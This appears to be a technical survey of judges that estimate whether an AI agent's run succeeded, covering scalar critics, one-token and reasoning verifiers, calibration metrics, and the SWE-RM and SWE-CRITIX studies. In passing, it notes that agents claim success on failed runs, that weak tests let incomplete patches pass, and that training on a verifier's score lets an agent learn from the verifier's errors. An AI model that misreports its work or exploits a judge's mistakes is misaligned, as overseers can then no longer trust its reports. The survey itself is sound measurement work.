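# Generative verifiers and scalar critics for judging whether an AI agent's run succeeded

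## What is being judged and how judges are compared

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task by running commands, searching, editing files or calling other software, and it uses each result to choose its next action. Agents often fail, and a failed run can look much like a successful one because the agent still reports that the job is done and hands in something plausible. Developers therefore use a second model, usually called a judge or verifier, to read the record of the run and estimate whether the agent has succeeded or will succeed. They use the estimate to pick the best of several attempts, to reward the agent during training, or to decide when a human should take over. Some judges return a number in one pass over the record. Others write an analysis before giving their estimate, which takes longer and costs more.

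### A run and its record

SWE-bench Verified is a widely used benchmark of 500 problems from open-source Python projects. In one problem, the web framework Django accepted usernames ending in a line break because the search pattern that checked them ended in `$`, which also matches just before a final line break. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reproduces the correct fix, which replaces `$` with `\Z` in two lines of one file. An agent given this problem might search the code for the username check, open the file, reproduce the fault with a short script, edit the two lines, run the existing tests and submit.

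Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues (2026), in *E-valuator*, give the notation. The user's request is o_0, the agent's action at step t is a_t, and the result that the environment returns is o_t. After step t the record is

H_t = (o_0, a_1, o_1, …, a_t, o_t).

The trajectory is the full record H_T, up to the last step T. A prefix is a record that stops earlier, such as everything before the first edit in the Django case. A judge v reads the record H_t up to step t and returns a score S_t = v(H_t). The success label Y is 1 if the final output is correct and 0 if it is not.

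### Where the success label comes from

For coding tasks, the label usually comes from unit tests. Each SWE-bench problem has tests that fail on the original code and pass once the issue is fixed, plus regression tests to check that nothing else broke. The agent sees neither set, and Y is 1 only if all of them pass. In a simulated shop or household, the environment's program checks the end state, for instance whether the agent bought the product the instructions described. A person or a language model has to read free-text answers to grade them. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (Zhang, Xiong and Wu, 2026) used a language model to compare each final answer with a reference answer, and on a subset the model agreed with human experts 90–95% of the time.

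Any of these labels can wrongly fail a correct run or pass an incorrect one. OpenAI audited 138 SWE-bench Verified problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently and found material flaws in 59.4% of them, so at least about a sixth of the whole benchmark is flawed. In one problem, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the problem description never mentions, so a correct fix that names its function differently crashes on import and gets a 0. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, a similar audit of the harder SWE-Bench Pro, estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken. Some of those had tests that checked too little, so incomplete fixes could pass.

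*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) describes such a case, in which the test for a curve-fitting function covers only data where both variables have missing values, and a wrong patch passed. How many wrong patches are found depends on how thorough the tests are. In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) wrote stronger tests for about half of SWE-bench Verified and rejected 19.78% of the patches that had passed, which lowered the leading agent's score from 78.8% to 62.2%.

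Human review is not a gold standard either. The evaluation organisation METR asked four maintainers to review 296 AI-written patches to their projects, without telling them who had written each patch (*Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main*, 2026). The maintainers would have rejected about half of the patches that passed the tests, even after METR adjusted for noise in their decisions. The adjustment matters because they accepted only 68% of the human-written patches that their projects had merged years before. Some of their objections concerned style rather than function, so maintainers' labels and test results partly measure different things.

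Some runs have no label. Raghu, Pandey and Pandey (2026), in *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification*, ran an agent on WebShop, a simulated online store. Excluding runs that ended in malformed output, 163 runs finished and 145 hit the step limit with no outcome. The unfinished runs were on average three times as long as the finished ones, so an evaluation on finished runs alone probably leaves out the harder tasks.

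### Finished and unfinished runs

Papers often treat "did this run succeed?" and "will this run succeed?" as one problem. They differ in what the judge does not know. Once a run has ended, the patch is right or wrong, and any uncertainty is due to the judge's limits as a reader. With a prefix, the outcome does not exist yet. Raghu and colleagues define the target as

q_t = P^π(Y = 1 | H_t),

where π is the policy, meaning the agent that will carry on from here. One could measure q_t by restarting that agent many times from the same point and counting successes. Reinforcement learning calls this quantity a value, and *AgentPRM* (2025) trains a model to predict a close relative of it, the expected success after a given action.

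The π in the formula matters because the same prefix can have different success probabilities under different agents. Suppose the agent in the Django example has spent ten steps in the wrong file. A strong agent may notice and recover, while a weak one may continue in that file. In *TACIT-Switch* (2026), a stronger model took over from a weaker one on 254 of 274 household tasks in the text game ALFWorld. Compared with letting the weaker model finish, the handovers rescued 113 runs that would have failed and spoiled two that would have succeeded. For those 113 runs, a judge that correctly forecast failure under the weaker model would have been wrong about the same prefixes under the stronger one.

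Whether a half-finished run succeeds can depend on which model finishes it. *AgentBaton* (2026) examines coding runs that a strong model starts and a weaker one finishes. It describes tasks on which the weaker model fails alone, fails after an early handover and succeeds after a later one. *Handoff Debt* (2026) finds that whether a model can resume an interrupted coding task depends on which model it is. One way to account for this is to tell the judge which model is acting. In *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026), a judge reasons about half-finished solutions to mathematics problems, and its prompt includes the solver's size (8B, or eight billion parameters) and average success rate (0.29).

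Forecasts are also harder to check, because one completed run is a single draw from q_t (Yao, Zeng and colleagues, 2026, *Before the Rollout Ends*). A prefix with a 70% chance of success still ends in failure three times in ten, so a judge that gave it 0.7 was right even if the run failed. Early in a run, there is also little evidence to judge from. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Last Step Matters*, asked agents on web-research and expert-question tasks to state their confidence at every step. On AUROC, a ranking measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the stated confidence averaged 0.85 at the last step, but no signal they tried passed 0.60 at the halfway point. A good result on finished trajectories is therefore weak evidence that a judge can warn of failure in time.

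### Three kinds of judge

A scalar critic is a language model with an added output layer, the value head, that turns a trajectory into one number in a single pass. A one-token verifier keeps the model's ordinary output layer and uses the probability of a single answer token, such as YES, as its score. A reasoning verifier writes an analysis of the trajectory before giving a verdict or score.

The literature mostly divides judges into "generative" and "scalar" (or "regression"), but the one-token verifier doesn't fit consistently into either category. *SWE-RM* (Shum, Hui and colleagues, 2025) describes its one-token verifier as generative classification. The verifier reads a coding trajectory and answers YES or NO, and the score is P(YES) / (P(YES) + P(NO)), so probabilities of 0.3 and 0.1 give 0.75. *SWE-World* (2026) also contrasts generative verification with regression, but its generative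 judge writes a predicted test report before it decides. By that standard, a one-token verifier belongs with the scalar critics because it writes nothing before its answer.

A reasoning verifier differs from a scalar critic in two ways. Its score comes from the model's existing vocabulary instead of a new layer, and the model can write out its reasoning before it answers. A one-token verifier differs from a scalar critic only in the first way. If a paper reports that "generative" judges outperform scalar critics but leaves out the one-token verifier, the reader cannot tell which of the two changes caused the improvement.

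### AUROC, ECE and the Brier score

Take five runs. Three succeeded, with scores 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and two failed, with scores 0.5 and 0.2.

AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen success scores above a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting half:

AUROC = (pairs in the right order + ½ · tied pairs) / (successes × failures).

There are 3 × 2 = 6 pairs here, and only one is in the wrong order (the success at 0.4 and the failure at 0.5), so AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so halving or squaring every score would not change it.

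Expected calibration error, ECE, asks whether the scores match observed frequencies. One sorts the N runs into bins B_1 … B_M by score and compares each bin's success rate with its average score:

ECE = Σ_m (|B_m| / N) · |success rate in B_m − average score in B_m|.

With two bins split at 0.5, the lower bin holds the scores 0.2 and 0.4, which average 0.3, and its success rate is 0.5. The upper bin's scores average 0.67, and its success rate is also 0.67. ECE is then 2/5 × 0.2 = 0.08. With five equal bins, the same scores give an ECE of 0.16, so two papers that bin differently do not report quite the same quantity.

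The Brier score is the mean squared difference between score and outcome, and lower is better:

Brier = (1/N) Σ_i (s_i − y_i)².

The Brier score for the five runs is (0.01 + 0.16 + 0.36 + 0.25 + 0.04) / 5 = 0.164. A judge that gave every run a 0.6 probability of success, the base rate, would score 0.24.

These measures can disagree completely. Suppose that 60% of a large set of runs succeed, and compare three judges:

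| Scores given | AUROC | ECE (ten bins) | Brier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 to every run | 0.5 | 0 | 0.2400 |
| 0.51 to successes, 0.49 to failures | 1 | 0.49 | 0.2401 |
| 1 to successes, 0 to failures | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The first judge has perfect calibration and knows nothing about any particular run. The second separates the runs perfectly, yet its numbers are badly off as probabilities. (Its ECE of 0.49 needs a bin boundary between the two scores. Fifteen equal bins put both in the same bin, and ECE drops to 0.098.) The Brier score can barely tell the two apart, because it adds up both kinds of error. If one groups runs by score, it splits into

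Brier = miscalibration − resolution + base rate × (1 − base rate),

where resolution measures how far success rates differ between score groups. For the first judge this is 0 − 0 + 0.24, and for the second 0.2401 − 0.24 + 0.24. ECE responds only to the first term, in absolute rather than squared form. The second judge is easy to repair, since anyone with labelled runs can map 0.51 to 1 and 0.49 to 0. No such map helps the first.

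Raghu and colleagues studied 201 customer-service runs from Tau2-Bench in which the agent almost always stated a confidence of 0.90, 0.95 or 1.00. They fitted an S-shaped curve to convert stated confidence into a probability of success. AUROC changed by 0.01. The log score, which is the average logarithm of the probability given to what actually happened, rose by 5.67, from far below that of a constant base-rate forecast to just above it. The curve corrected the scale of the stated confidences and showed that they contained little information about whether a run succeeded.

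Bad labels limit how well a judge can score on all of these metrics. If 60 of 100 runs pass their tests and a fifth of those passes are wrong, as in SWE-ABS, a flawless judge would score 48 runs at 1 and 52 at 0. Measured against the test labels, its AUROC would be 0.90 and its Brier score would be 0.12.

### Ranking attempts and deciding when to hand over

How much the scale of a judge's scores matters depends on how they are used. To choose the best of several attempts at one task, a judge only has to put them in the right order. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026), for example, is a framework that compares candidate trajectories in pairs and submits the winner. More generally, Yao and colleagues prove that if the scores order every pair as the true success probabilities do, the candidate with the highest score also has the highest probability of success, whatever the gaps between the scores. Adding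 a different constant to the scores on each task doesn't change the choice, since the constant cancels in every comparison.

Deferral to a human has no such slack. Say a failed run costs L and a handover costs h, and assume for simplicity that the human always succeeds. Letting the agent continue has an expected cost of (1 − q)L, so one should hand over when

q < 1 − h/L.

If a failure costs 100 and an engineer's time costs 20, the threshold is 0.8. Both of the flawed judges in the table would send every run to the engineer, even though the second had identified the successes perfectly.

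Miscalibration is worse when it varies from task to task. Suppose a judge gives a success 0.9 and a failure 0.8 on one task, and a success 0.3 and a failure 0.2 on another. It picks the right attempt both times, but no single threshold separates the successes from the failures. Rescaling the scores doesn't help, because the failure at 0.8 stays above the success at 0.3. Conversely, a judge can do well on a mixed set of tasks by recognising which are hard, yet do no better than chance at comparing attempts at the same task. For this reason, Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026) also compute AUROC within tasks in *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*.

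Shum and colleagues compared two of their early verifiers in both uses. The two improved best-of-several selection by almost the same amount, 4.7 and 4.5 percentage points, but differed by 0.095 in AUROC and threefold in ECE. When used as reward signals in training, one gave steady improvement and the other led to collapse. Because the comparison covers only one pair of small models, it cannot separate the effect of ranking from that of calibration. It does show that verifiers with similar best-of-several results, the figure that papers on coding verifiers have mostly reported, can differ greatly in ranking, calibration and usefulness for training.

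Even a calibrated score does not determine how often a deferral rule will interrupt good runs. If the system checks the score after every step, one dip below the threshold stops a run that would have succeeded, and each further check can only add to that risk. Sadhuka and colleagues therefore set their threshold from the lowest score that each successful run in a calibration set reaches.

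## Judges that score a trajectory in one pass

A language model has two parts, a backbone and an output layer. The backbone holds nearly all the weights and turns a text into a list of numbers at every position, called the hidden state. The output layer turns the hidden state at the last position into a probability for each token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. A one-token verifier uses the output layer unchanged, while a scalar critic gets its score from the value head instead. The arithmetic is almost the same in both designs.

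### From a trajectory to a number

To have a critic judge the Django run, a developer first writes the run out as one long text: the issue, every command and its result, and the final patch. The backbone processes this text in one pass. Each position draws on everything before it, so the hidden state at the last token can carry information about the whole run. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, describe the simplest head, a list of weights u as long as the hidden state h. The score is the weighted sum

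r = u · h = u_1 h_1 + u_2 h_2 + … + u_D h_D.

If the hidden state has 2,048 entries, the head has 2,048 weights, while the backbone has billions. The sum r can be any number, so the logistic function σ(r) = 1 / (1 + e^(−r)) maps it to a value between 0 and 1. For example, r = 1.1 becomes 0.75.

Some critics use more than the last position. The verifier in *Learning When Diffusion Language Models Should Regenerate* (2026) averages the hidden states over the whole response and passes the average through a two-layer network (the head). It judges text from a diffusion model, which fills in masked text, but the same construction would also work for agent runs. Training leaves the backbone's weights frozen and changes only the head and an adapter, a small set of extra weights that adjusts what the backbone computes. Together these come to about 1% of the backbone's size. The adapter can reshape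 the hidden state so that evidence about success is easier for the head to use.

A head can also give a score after every token, so a single pass over an agent's trajectory scores every prefix. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021) compared this with a single score per solution. The single-score verifier learned faster at first but soon overfitted, and the token-by-token verifier ended up better. The paper suggests this is because scoring every position pushes the model to judge the reasoning throughout instead of memorising final answers.

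### What the training loss makes the number mean

Two critics with identical architecture can output quite different quantities, depending on the loss, the measure of error that training reduces. The usual choice for finished runs is cross-entropy on the outcome:

L = −[Y log s + (1 − Y) log(1 − s)],

where s is the score after the logistic function and Y is 1 for success. A success scored 0.9 costs 0.11, and a success scored 0.1 costs 2.30. Among runs that look alike to the critic, of which a share q succeed, the average loss is lowest at s = q. The score is therefore an estimate of a probability, but of the probability in the training data. Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Verifiers*, always train on equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions. Suppose a critic trained that way is moved to an agent that succeeds 20% of the time. If nothing else changes, the odds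 behind every score are four times too high, so a score of 0.8 (odds of 4 to 1) should be 0.5.

Squared error on observed returns is the second option:

L = (s − G)²,

where the return G is the total reward from this point on. If the only reward is 1 for a success at the end, G equals Y and the average loss is the Brier score, which is also lowest at s = q. It is gentler on confident mistakes than cross-entropy: a success scored 0.01 costs 0.98 instead of 4.6. Many reinforcement-learning set-ups also discount later rewards by a factor γ per step, and then the score is no longer a success probability. With γ = 0.99, a prefix that is certain to succeed in 50 steps has a target of only 0.61.

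Both losses give every prefix of a run the same label, up to discounting. If an agent works well for 30 steps and then deletes the wrong file, all 30 good prefixes count as failures. Temporal-difference learning uses the critic's own next score as the target:

L = (V(H_t) − [R_{t+1} + γ V(H_{t+1})])²,

where V is the critic's score, R is any reward received at that step, and the part in square brackets stays fixed during the update. At the last step the target is simply the outcome. Say a critic gives 0.7 after step 10 and 0.4 after step 11, when a test fails, but the agent recovers and succeeds. The observed return for step 10 is 1, while the temporal-difference target (without discounting) is 0.4. That second target reflects what the critic has learned from every run that resembled this one at step 11, so it is less noisy than a single outcome. The risk is that the 0.4 is wrong, in which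 case the error spreads backwards to earlier steps.

The fourth loss needs no probabilities at all. The Bradley-Terry loss takes a pair of attempts, one better than the other, and depends only on the difference between their scores:

L = −log σ(r⁺ − r⁻).

Here are three critics scoring the same successful and failed attempt:

| Score of the success | Score of the failure | Loss | σ(success) | σ(failure) |
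|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.31 | 0.88 | 0.73 |
| 102 | 101 | 0.31 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| −5 | −6 | 0.31 | 0.007 | 0.002 |

The Bradley-Terry loss depends only on the gap between two attempts' scores, so pairs with the same gap have the same loss even when reading σ(r) as a chance of success would give different answers. For a gap of 1, σ(1) = 0.73 is the probability that the first attempt beats the second, which would be the same if both were hopeless. When the pairs come from the same task, all of that task's scores can shift up or down together without changing the loss, and a task on which every attempt fails supplies no success-failure pairs. The size of the gaps also depends partly on how long the critic is trained. If it already orders a pair correctly, widening the gap from 1 to 5 cuts the loss from 0.31 to 0.007, so longer training stretches the scores. A Bradley-Terry critic is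 therefore a reasonable tool for choosing between attempts, but its scores are poorly suited to a fixed handover threshold.

### Probes on the agent's own hidden states

The smallest scalar critic trains only the head and leaves the backbone untouched. If that backbone is the acting agent itself, the critic is a linear probe. The idea is that the agent's hidden state may already contain evidence about how the run is going, which a weighted sum can extract. *From Actions to Understanding* (2026) fits a separate probe for each step t and layer of the model,

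ŷ_t = σ(W_t h_t + b_t),

with labels from a step-by-step reward instead of the final outcome. The agent computes h_t anyway, so the probe adds almost no work. It does need access to the agent's internals, which the companies behind closed models do not usually give.

Runs that go wrong are often longer, and the hidden state carries information about position, so a probe that looks informative might only be measuring length. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues replayed the runs of an open-weight agent up to turns 1, 3, 5 and 10 and took the hidden state of the last token at four of its 40 layers. They kept all runs of a task on the same side of the split between training and test data. To check whether the probes detected anything beyond length, they compared them with a baseline that used only the token position, its logarithm and the number of turns.

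The evidence is also not always in a form that a weighted sum can use. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026), probes predict whether a model will succeed before it begins to answer. For OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-20B at its high reasoning setting, a linear probe reached an AUROC of 0.64 on majority votes over five answers, and a probe with one extra layer of 256 units reached 0.76. But when the target was a success rate instead of a yes or no, the larger probe's performance fell more than the linear probe's at high reasoning effort.

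### One-token verifiers

A one-token verifier gets the same text as a scalar critic, followed by a question such as whether the assistant resolved the request. In terms of the log-probabilities l_YES and l_NO of the two answers, its score is

s = exp(l_YES) / (exp(l_YES) + exp(l_NO)).

The output layer holds one list of weights for each token in the vocabulary. Before the model converts them into probabilities, the raw scores of the two answers are u_YES · h and u_NO · h. The conversion subtracts the same constant from both, so the constant cancels and

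s = σ(l_YES − l_NO) = σ((u_YES − u_NO) · h).

This is a linear value head whose weights are the difference between two rows of the output layer. Keeping the output layer therefore doesn't give the judge more computation or let it represent a richer class of functions. The judge still has to reach its estimate in one pass, however hard the run is to judge.

The training loss barely changes either. Developers train these verifiers by ordinary next-token prediction, which for a successful run means minimising −log P(YES). That splits exactly into

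−log P(YES) = −log s − log(P(YES) + P(NO)).

The first term is the cross-entropy loss of a scalar critic. The second penalises any probability the model gives to tokens other than YES and NO, and it falls to zero once the model has learned to answer only with those two.

The starting point does change, however. A new head usually starts from random weights, while the difference between the YES and NO rows is already meaningful, so a one-token verifier can give a sensible score before any verifier training. This should help most when labelled runs are scarce. The model also keeps its ability to write, so developers can train it on other text at the same time or later have it reason before answering. Zhang and colleagues do the first. Their direct verifier skips the division and uses P(Yes) alone, which makes little difference once training has left the other tokens with almost no probability.

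No published study appears to have swapped a value head for a YES/NO token on the same agent trajectories and the same base model. The nearest comparison is by Razin and colleagues, who trained both kinds of judge from six language models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, on pairs of chat responses or of solutions to mathematics problems. The figures are the share of unseen pairs that each kind put in the right order, averaged over the six models:

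| Trained on | Tested on | Value head | Yes token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | New chat pairs | 0.752 | 0.714 |
| Chat | Chat pairs, reworded or translated | 0.665 | 0.666 |
| Chat | Mathematics and code | 0.621 | 0.616 |
| Mathematics | New mathematics pairs | 0.971 | 0.979 |
| Mathematics | A different mathematics set | 0.988 | 0.918 |
| Mathematics | Chat and code | 0.505 | 0.563 |

Neither kind is consistently better. This fits the algebra above and the paper's own analysis, in which training affects both kinds mainly through the hidden state. But the comparison is confounded by the training loss, because the value heads were trained with the Bradley-Terry loss and the Yes-token judges with next-token prediction. The texts were short (at most 512 tokens for each prompt or response), and the study did not measure calibration.

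Zhang and colleagues report that token-based verifiers outperformed discriminative ones, their name for scalar critics, on mathematics and string-manipulation problems. Their discriminative verifier is hard to tell apart from a token-based one, since it applies the logistic function to the raw score of a special token in the vocabulary. By default, their token-based verifiers were also trained to write correct solutions, and the discriminative ones were not. This extra training could explain the advantage as easily as the choice of output could.

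### SWE-Gym's verifier

Pan, Wang and colleagues (2024) introduced one of the first one-token verifiers for coding agents in *Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym*. They built 2,438 practice tasks from 11 Python projects and trained a 32-billion-parameter model on 2,636 runs, half of them successful, to answer YES or NO to whether a run succeeded. Their agent solved 20.6% of SWE-bench Verified with one attempt per problem and 32.0% when the verifier picked one of 16 attempts. A perfect verifier would have reached 42.8%, so this one achieved about half of the possible gain.

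Two of their side experiments suggest how easily such a verifier overfits. Training a small adapter worked better than training all the weights (29.8% against 27.2% with eight attempts). The source of the runs used for training mattered more, with results levelling off at around 22% when all the runs came from the stronger Claude and GPT models, against about 27% when the mix included runs by the agent whose attempts the verifier would rank. *R2E-Gym* (2025) used the same formula with a 14-billion-parameter model.

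### SWE-RM

Shum and colleagues applied this method at a larger scale in December 2025. Their model, SWE-RM, starts from Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion parameters, about 3 billion of them active per token. Three models (Claude Sonnet 4 and two versions of Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder, Max and the smaller Flash) produced over 400,000 runs on tasks from four collections, including SWE-Gym, and about 100,000 of the runs were usable. The team labelled each usable run using its task's tests and dropped tasks that no run had solved, since many probably had unfair tests or vague descriptions.

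More training data greatly improved calibration. A verifier trained on 500 runs had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.481, about seven times that of one trained on 100,000. Selection among attempts improved as the training set grew to about 25,000 runs, but little beyond that. When the verifier was trained on fewer than 5,000 runs, giving it more attempts to choose from could make the result worse, because each extra attempt was another chance for a bad run to get a mistakenly high score.

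The team then held the amount of data fixed and varied the ratio of successes to failures. The test runs came from Qwen3-Coder-Flash and Qwen3-Coder-Max:

| Successes : failures | Share of successes | AUROC, Flash | ECE, Flash | AUROC, Max | ECE, Max |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2:1 | 67% | 0.805 | 0.080 | 0.755 | 0.121 |
| 1:1 | 50% | 0.782 | 0.132 | 0.734 | 0.157 |
| 1:2 | 33% | 0.789 | 0.235 | 0.736 | 0.371 |
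| 1:4 | 20% | 0.789 | 0.185 | 0.742 | 0.299 |
| 1:8 | 11% | 0.778 | 0.349 | 0.738 | 0.541 |

AUROC hardly changes, but ECE more than quadruples. The base rate probably explains much of this. In the 1:8 data 11% of runs succeed, but Max solves 67% of its test problems. A verifier that predicted success at the training rate would score Max's runs about 0.56 too low on average, which is close to the measured ECE of 0.541. The explanation fits Flash less well, because Flash solves 51.6% of its problems, closest to the rate in the 1:1 data, yet the 2:1 verifier was better calibrated on it. Even so, the advantage of the 2:1 ratio may depend more on how often these two agents succeed than on anything true of verifiers in general. The best ratio could be quite different for an agent that usually fails.

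Mixing runs from different agents raised AUROC by about 0.02 over using either the tested agent's own runs or Claude's alone. Among task collections, SWE-rebench alone gave the highest AUROC (0.814 on Flash and 0.774 on Max), slightly above a blend of three. Shum and colleagues still chose a blend for its calibration and the additional data it supplied.

They compared the finished SWE-RM with SWE-Gym's verifier and with the one from DeepSWE, an improved version of R2E-Gym's. "Solved" is the share of SWE-bench Verified problems solved when the verifier picks from 32 attempts:

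| Runs by | Measure | SWE-Gym | DeepSWE | SWE-RM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands-LM-32B | AUROC | 0.718 | 0.732 | 0.748 |
| OpenHands-LM-32B | ECE | 0.164 | 0.118 | 0.080 |
| OpenHands-LM-32B | Solved | 41.6% | 44.6% | 48.8% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Flash | AUROC | 0.776 | 0.758 | 0.783 |
| Qwen3-Coder-Flash | ECE | 0.223 | 0.124 | 0.051 |
| Qwen3-Coder-Flash | Solved | 51.2% | 53.2% | 62.0% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Max | AUROC | 0.752 | 0.740 | 0.768 |
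| Qwen3-Coder-Max | ECE | 0.283 | 0.139 | 0.047 |
| Qwen3-Coder-Max | Solved | 65.4% | 66.2% | 74.6% |

SWE-RM is best on every measure, but by uneven margins. On Flash's runs, its AUROC is only 0.007 higher than that of the older SWE-Gym verifier, but the runs it selects solve 62.0% of the problems, compared with 51.2% for SWE-Gym's. Flash's single attempts solve 51.6%, so selecting with SWE-Gym's verifier gave no improvement. AUROC here pools all 500 problems, so it partly measures how well a verifier separates easy problems from hard ones, rather than good attempts from bad. A few failed runs with very high scores would also lower the solve rate without changing AUROC much.

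The comparison does not show which difference between the two verifiers explains their results. SWE-RM started from a newer base model, was trained on nearly 40 times as many runs as SWE-Gym's verifier, and can take in 256,000 tokens, compared with 32,000. The length limit alone had a considerable effect in a separate test, where a 32,000-token window was long enough to score only 12.5% of runs and selection reached 67.4%, compared with 74.4% at the full length. SWE-RM stands out most clearly in calibration, since several verifiers from the data experiments had a higher AUROC than it did on Flash's runs.

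Its selection results are no longer the highest. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026), Scout, a trained verifier with only 4 billion parameters, reached 78.0% on SWE-bench Verified. Scout chose from a different pool of attempts, so the figures do not show which verifier is better.

### SWE-RM as a training reward

The two early verifiers improved selection equally but had different effects when used as training rewards. Both were trained on 20,000 runs. Verifier A, which led to steady improvement, was trained on a 2:1 ratio of successes to failures from a mixture of agents and task collections. Verifier B, which led to collapse, was trained on a 1:4 ratio from one outside agent and one collection. In the separate experiments, none of these choices changed AUROC by more than about 0.04, so no single choice readily explains the 0.095 AUROC gap between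 A and B. On eight randomly chosen problems, A's scores for successes and failures were far enough apart to set a threshold between them, while B's overlapped.

Shum and colleagues give a theoretical reason why calibration should matter here. Policy-gradient training makes each sampled run more likely in proportion to its reward, and they argue that a calibrated reward produces the same average update as the true labels would. Calibration alone cannot guarantee that, because the reward also has to separate good runs from bad ones. A judge that scores every run at the base rate of success is perfectly calibrated, but its constant reward weights every run equally, so the updates cancel on average and the agent learns nothing.

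The main training experiment added SWE-RM's score to a reward based on tests. The resulting agent solved 54.8% of SWE-bench Verified in one attempt, against 51.8% with tests alone. SWE-RM's score on its own gave faster progress early on but weaker results later, probably because the agent was by then learning from the verifier's mistakes. On four other coding benchmarks it roughly matched the tests. A third verifier, trained on only 5,000 runs, did far worse. The agent it trained scored 15.0% on Terminal Bench, a set of command-line tasks, against 31.3% for the agent trained on SWE-RM's score. The paper calls this verifier "poorly calibrated", but its AUROC was also lower, so the failure cannot be attributed to calibration alone.

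## Judges that reason before they answer

A one-pass judge scores a whole run without first writing out any reasoning. Suppose an agent's third command shows that a package failed to install, and forty steps later the agent reports that every test using the package passed. The judge has to connect the two within the single pass that produces its score. A reasoning verifier can write down what the third command showed, compare it with the final message and draw a conclusion before giving its verdict. The verdict depends partly on this written analysis, so a faulty analysis can lead to the wrong verdict.

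### A critique before the verdict

Zhang and colleagues trained an influential early example in 2024, using solutions to mathematics and string-manipulation problems rather than agent runs. Their verifier reads a problem x and a solution y, writes a critique v, and then answers whether the solution is correct. Because any one critique may contain a mistake, the verifier writes K of them (usually 32) and averages the probability of Yes:

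s = (1/K) Σ_i P(Yes | x, y, v_i).

A critique that finds an error should be followed by a low probability of Yes, so the average probability, s, is close to the share of critiques that approve the solution. For example, if four critiques give 0.97, 0.02, 0.95 and 0.98, then s is 0.73, close to the three-quarters that approve. Writing more critiques reduces the random error in s but cannot remove a mistake that nearly all of them repeat.

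The verifier is trained by ordinary next-token prediction on critiques followed by the right verdict. A program wrote the critiques for the string problems. Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro wrote those for GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and the team kept the ones that reached the right verdict. This filter is weak because the verdict is either Yes or No, so a critique with worthless reasoning still has an even chance of ending in the right one. The team therefore also showed Gemini a reference solution while it wrote. The verifier trained on these critiques picked a correct answer out of 16 on 91.7% of problems, compared with 87.8% when Gemini wrote the critiques without a reference solution.

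In one GSM8K problem, two streaming services normally cost $10 a month each, but the proposed solution counts only $10 for both. The scalar critic scored the solution 0.999. The reasoning verifier calculated the bundle's price, identified the missing $10 and gave the solution an average score of 0.0015.

The paper's best-known results are rises from 73% to 93.4% on GSM8K, from 5% to 45.3% on the string problems, and from 28% to 44.6% on competition mathematics that was harder than the training problems. All three are measured against single attempts with no verifier, so they overstate the advantage over a scalar critic. In the direct comparison on competition mathematics, the reasoning verifier needed 6.4 times fewer candidate solutions to match the scalar critic's best result. The one-token version, which wrote no critique, did about as well as the scalar critic or slightly better, so most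 of the gain came with the critiques and not with the change of output layer. But the critiques, which explained what was wrong with each solution, also gave the verifier training material that the scalar critic lacked.

### Training a critic for coding runs

Coding runs are much longer than school mathematics solutions, and the evidence of failure may be spread across dozens of commands. In *SWE-CRITIX*, published in October, Hu and Chong (2026) trained a reasoning verifier to judge such runs. They started from CoderForge-Preview, a public collection of 258,000 runs on about 51,000 coding issues, all by one agent (the OpenHands framework with Qwen3-Coder-480B). They dropped runs that were longer than 64,000 tokens or had no final patch, which removed 16% of the data. They used a random fifth of the issues, with all their runs, as the test set.

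To obtain critiques, Hu and Chong had GPT-5.5 compare pairs of runs at the same issue, one successful and one failed. It summarised what the agent did in each run, classified the agent's mistakes using a fixed list, and explained why the run succeeded or failed. Hu and Chong used pairs because earlier work had found that language models judge better when they compare items than when they judge one at a time. They then rewrote the comparisons as critiques of single runs, since the finished verifier would see only one run at a time. They used the resulting 10,390 training examples to fine-tune a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that already reasoned before answering.

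After the rewriting, a model trained on the results could learn to state causes of failure that it cannot check. The successful run shows which file needed the fix, so a teacher given that run may explain the failed one in terms that nobody could work out from the failed run alone.

The second stage, reinforcement learning, needed no written critiques. For each of about 109,000 further runs, half of them successful, the model wrote eight analyses with verdicts. A verdict that matched the test results earned +1, any other answer earned −1, and training made the better-scoring analyses more likely. The reward did not depend on whether the analysis was sound. This stage took 533 hours on 128 of Huawei's AI chips, compared with 15 hours for the fine-tuning.

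On the 43,445 test runs, accuracy rose from 57% to 66% and then to 78%. The counts that Hu and Chong report allow a comparison with a judge that always answers YES:

| Judge | Accuracy | Successes recognised | Failures recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always YES | 66.2% | 100% | 0% |
| Before training | 56.6% | 85.4% | 0.3% |
| After fine-tuning | 65.6% | 67.3% | 62.4% |
| After reinforcement learning | 78.1% | 85.2% | 64.1% |

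About 66% of the test runs succeeded, so a judge that always answered YES would be right slightly more often than the fine-tuned model. The untrained model did worse than always answering YES because it gave no readable verdict on thousands of runs. It wrote out its reasoning, but this was not enough to make it a useful judge, as it answered NO only 68 times and recognised 51 of 14,704 failures.

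Fine-tuning made the model answer NO more often, but it then rejected a third of the successful runs. Reinforcement learning mainly reduced these false rejections. The share of successful runs the model accepted rose by 18 percentage points, while the share of failed runs it rejected rose by less than 2. The final model still accepts 36% of failed runs, and its NO answers are correct 69% of the time.

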